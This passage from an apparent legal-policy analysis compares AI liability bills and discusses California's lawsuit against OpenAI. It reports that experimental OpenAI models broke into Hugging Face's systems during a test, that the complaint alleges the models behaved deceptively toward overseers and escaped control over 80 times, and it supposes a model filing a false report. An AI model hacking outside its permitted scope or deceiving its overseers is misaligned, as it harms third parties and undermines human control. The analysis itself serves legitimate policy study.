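| CLAIM Act | Developers | Easier claims by third parties | Presented as a bill on developers | Discussion draft, October 2026 |
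| Senate duty-of-care bill | Developers of the most capable models | Design aimed at preventing catastrophic risks | Presented as a bill on developers | Under negotiation in September 2026, without a published text |
| AI Liability Directive | Mainly providers and deployers | Fault, with help on proof | No special rule | Withdrawn in 2025 |

Lawmakers have mostly written these proposals for software. The AI LEAD Act covers an AI system that runs on hardware, but its definition of an AI system lists only software, data systems, applications and similar tools. In variant 1, the bystanders could sue the application company under the Act if the chip error made the whole system defective, but they would sue the chipmaker under state law. Leaving out hardware does little harm here, because ordinary product liability already handles faulty chips fairly well. It would matter more in variant 4 if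 the hardware supplier's engineers had compressed the model, though they might then count as developers who substantially modified it.

None of the American bills is close to becoming law. AIP's *Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development (AI LEAD) Act* lists four cosponsors, two of them Republicans, and no action after the bill's introduction. Any bill that hasn't passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse. Durbin is leaving the Senate, so another senator would have to take over as the AI LEAD Act's lead sponsor.

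### California's suit against OpenAI

A case already in court may clarify developers' responsibility more than the bills do. During a test in July 2026, experimental OpenAI models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November. The arguments about components and integration don't arise because OpenAI trained the models and set up and ran the test itself, so it can't blame an application company for a bad target or a missing check.

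Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that the suit relies on California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws. A public nuisance interferes with rights that a community or many people share. Because the suit doesn't use product liability, the state doesn't need to prove a defect or a safer design.

Whether OpenAI should answer for the attack depends largely on what it could foresee. The California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI was testing models it knew were dangerous, in a flawed environment and without proper oversight. It alleges that OpenAI knew its models behaved unpredictably and often deceptively, and that the company deliberately left out safeguards during testing.

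If a court accepted this reasoning, developers would find it harder to defend negligence claims by arguing that nobody could have predicted a particular failure. To answer that defence, a claimant might need to show only that the developer knew its models sometimes deceive their overseers. The bystanders in variant 2 could then make the same argument about the false report.

In *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, Boone (2026) reports that OpenAI's spokesperson responded that the suit singles out one company for a challenge every major AI lab has identified. The company also pointed to its published reports and stronger safeguards. Industry-wide knowledge of the problem may show that OpenAI was no more careless than its competitors, but it also supports the state's claim that the danger was foreseeable.

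The case could also affect how openly developers report failures. According to the complaint, OpenAI told the attorney general that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Xinhua reports that OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents. If admitting failures makes developers easier to sue, they have a reason to disclose less. But the state also accuses OpenAI of misleading the public about safety, so hiding failures is legally risky too.

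The state wants court orders to change OpenAI's practices, the surrender of profits from the alleged violations, restitution, and civil penalties of $2,500 per violation for each of the two defendants. If a court counted 80 incidents as one violation each, the penalties would be $400,000. It could instead count misleading statements to users, which might produce a far larger total. For a company of OpenAI's size, the orders and the loss of profits would probably matter more than the penalties.

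The suit seeks no damages for Hugging Face, and several of the proposed laws would apply poorly to its situation. The AI LEAD Act covers financial harm but wouldn't let a company such as Hugging Face sue. Defects under the Act are also assessed at the time of sale or distribution, and OpenAI was still testing these models. The Hawley-Murphy bill would apply better, because it concerns hacking by AI agents and doesn't require a sale.
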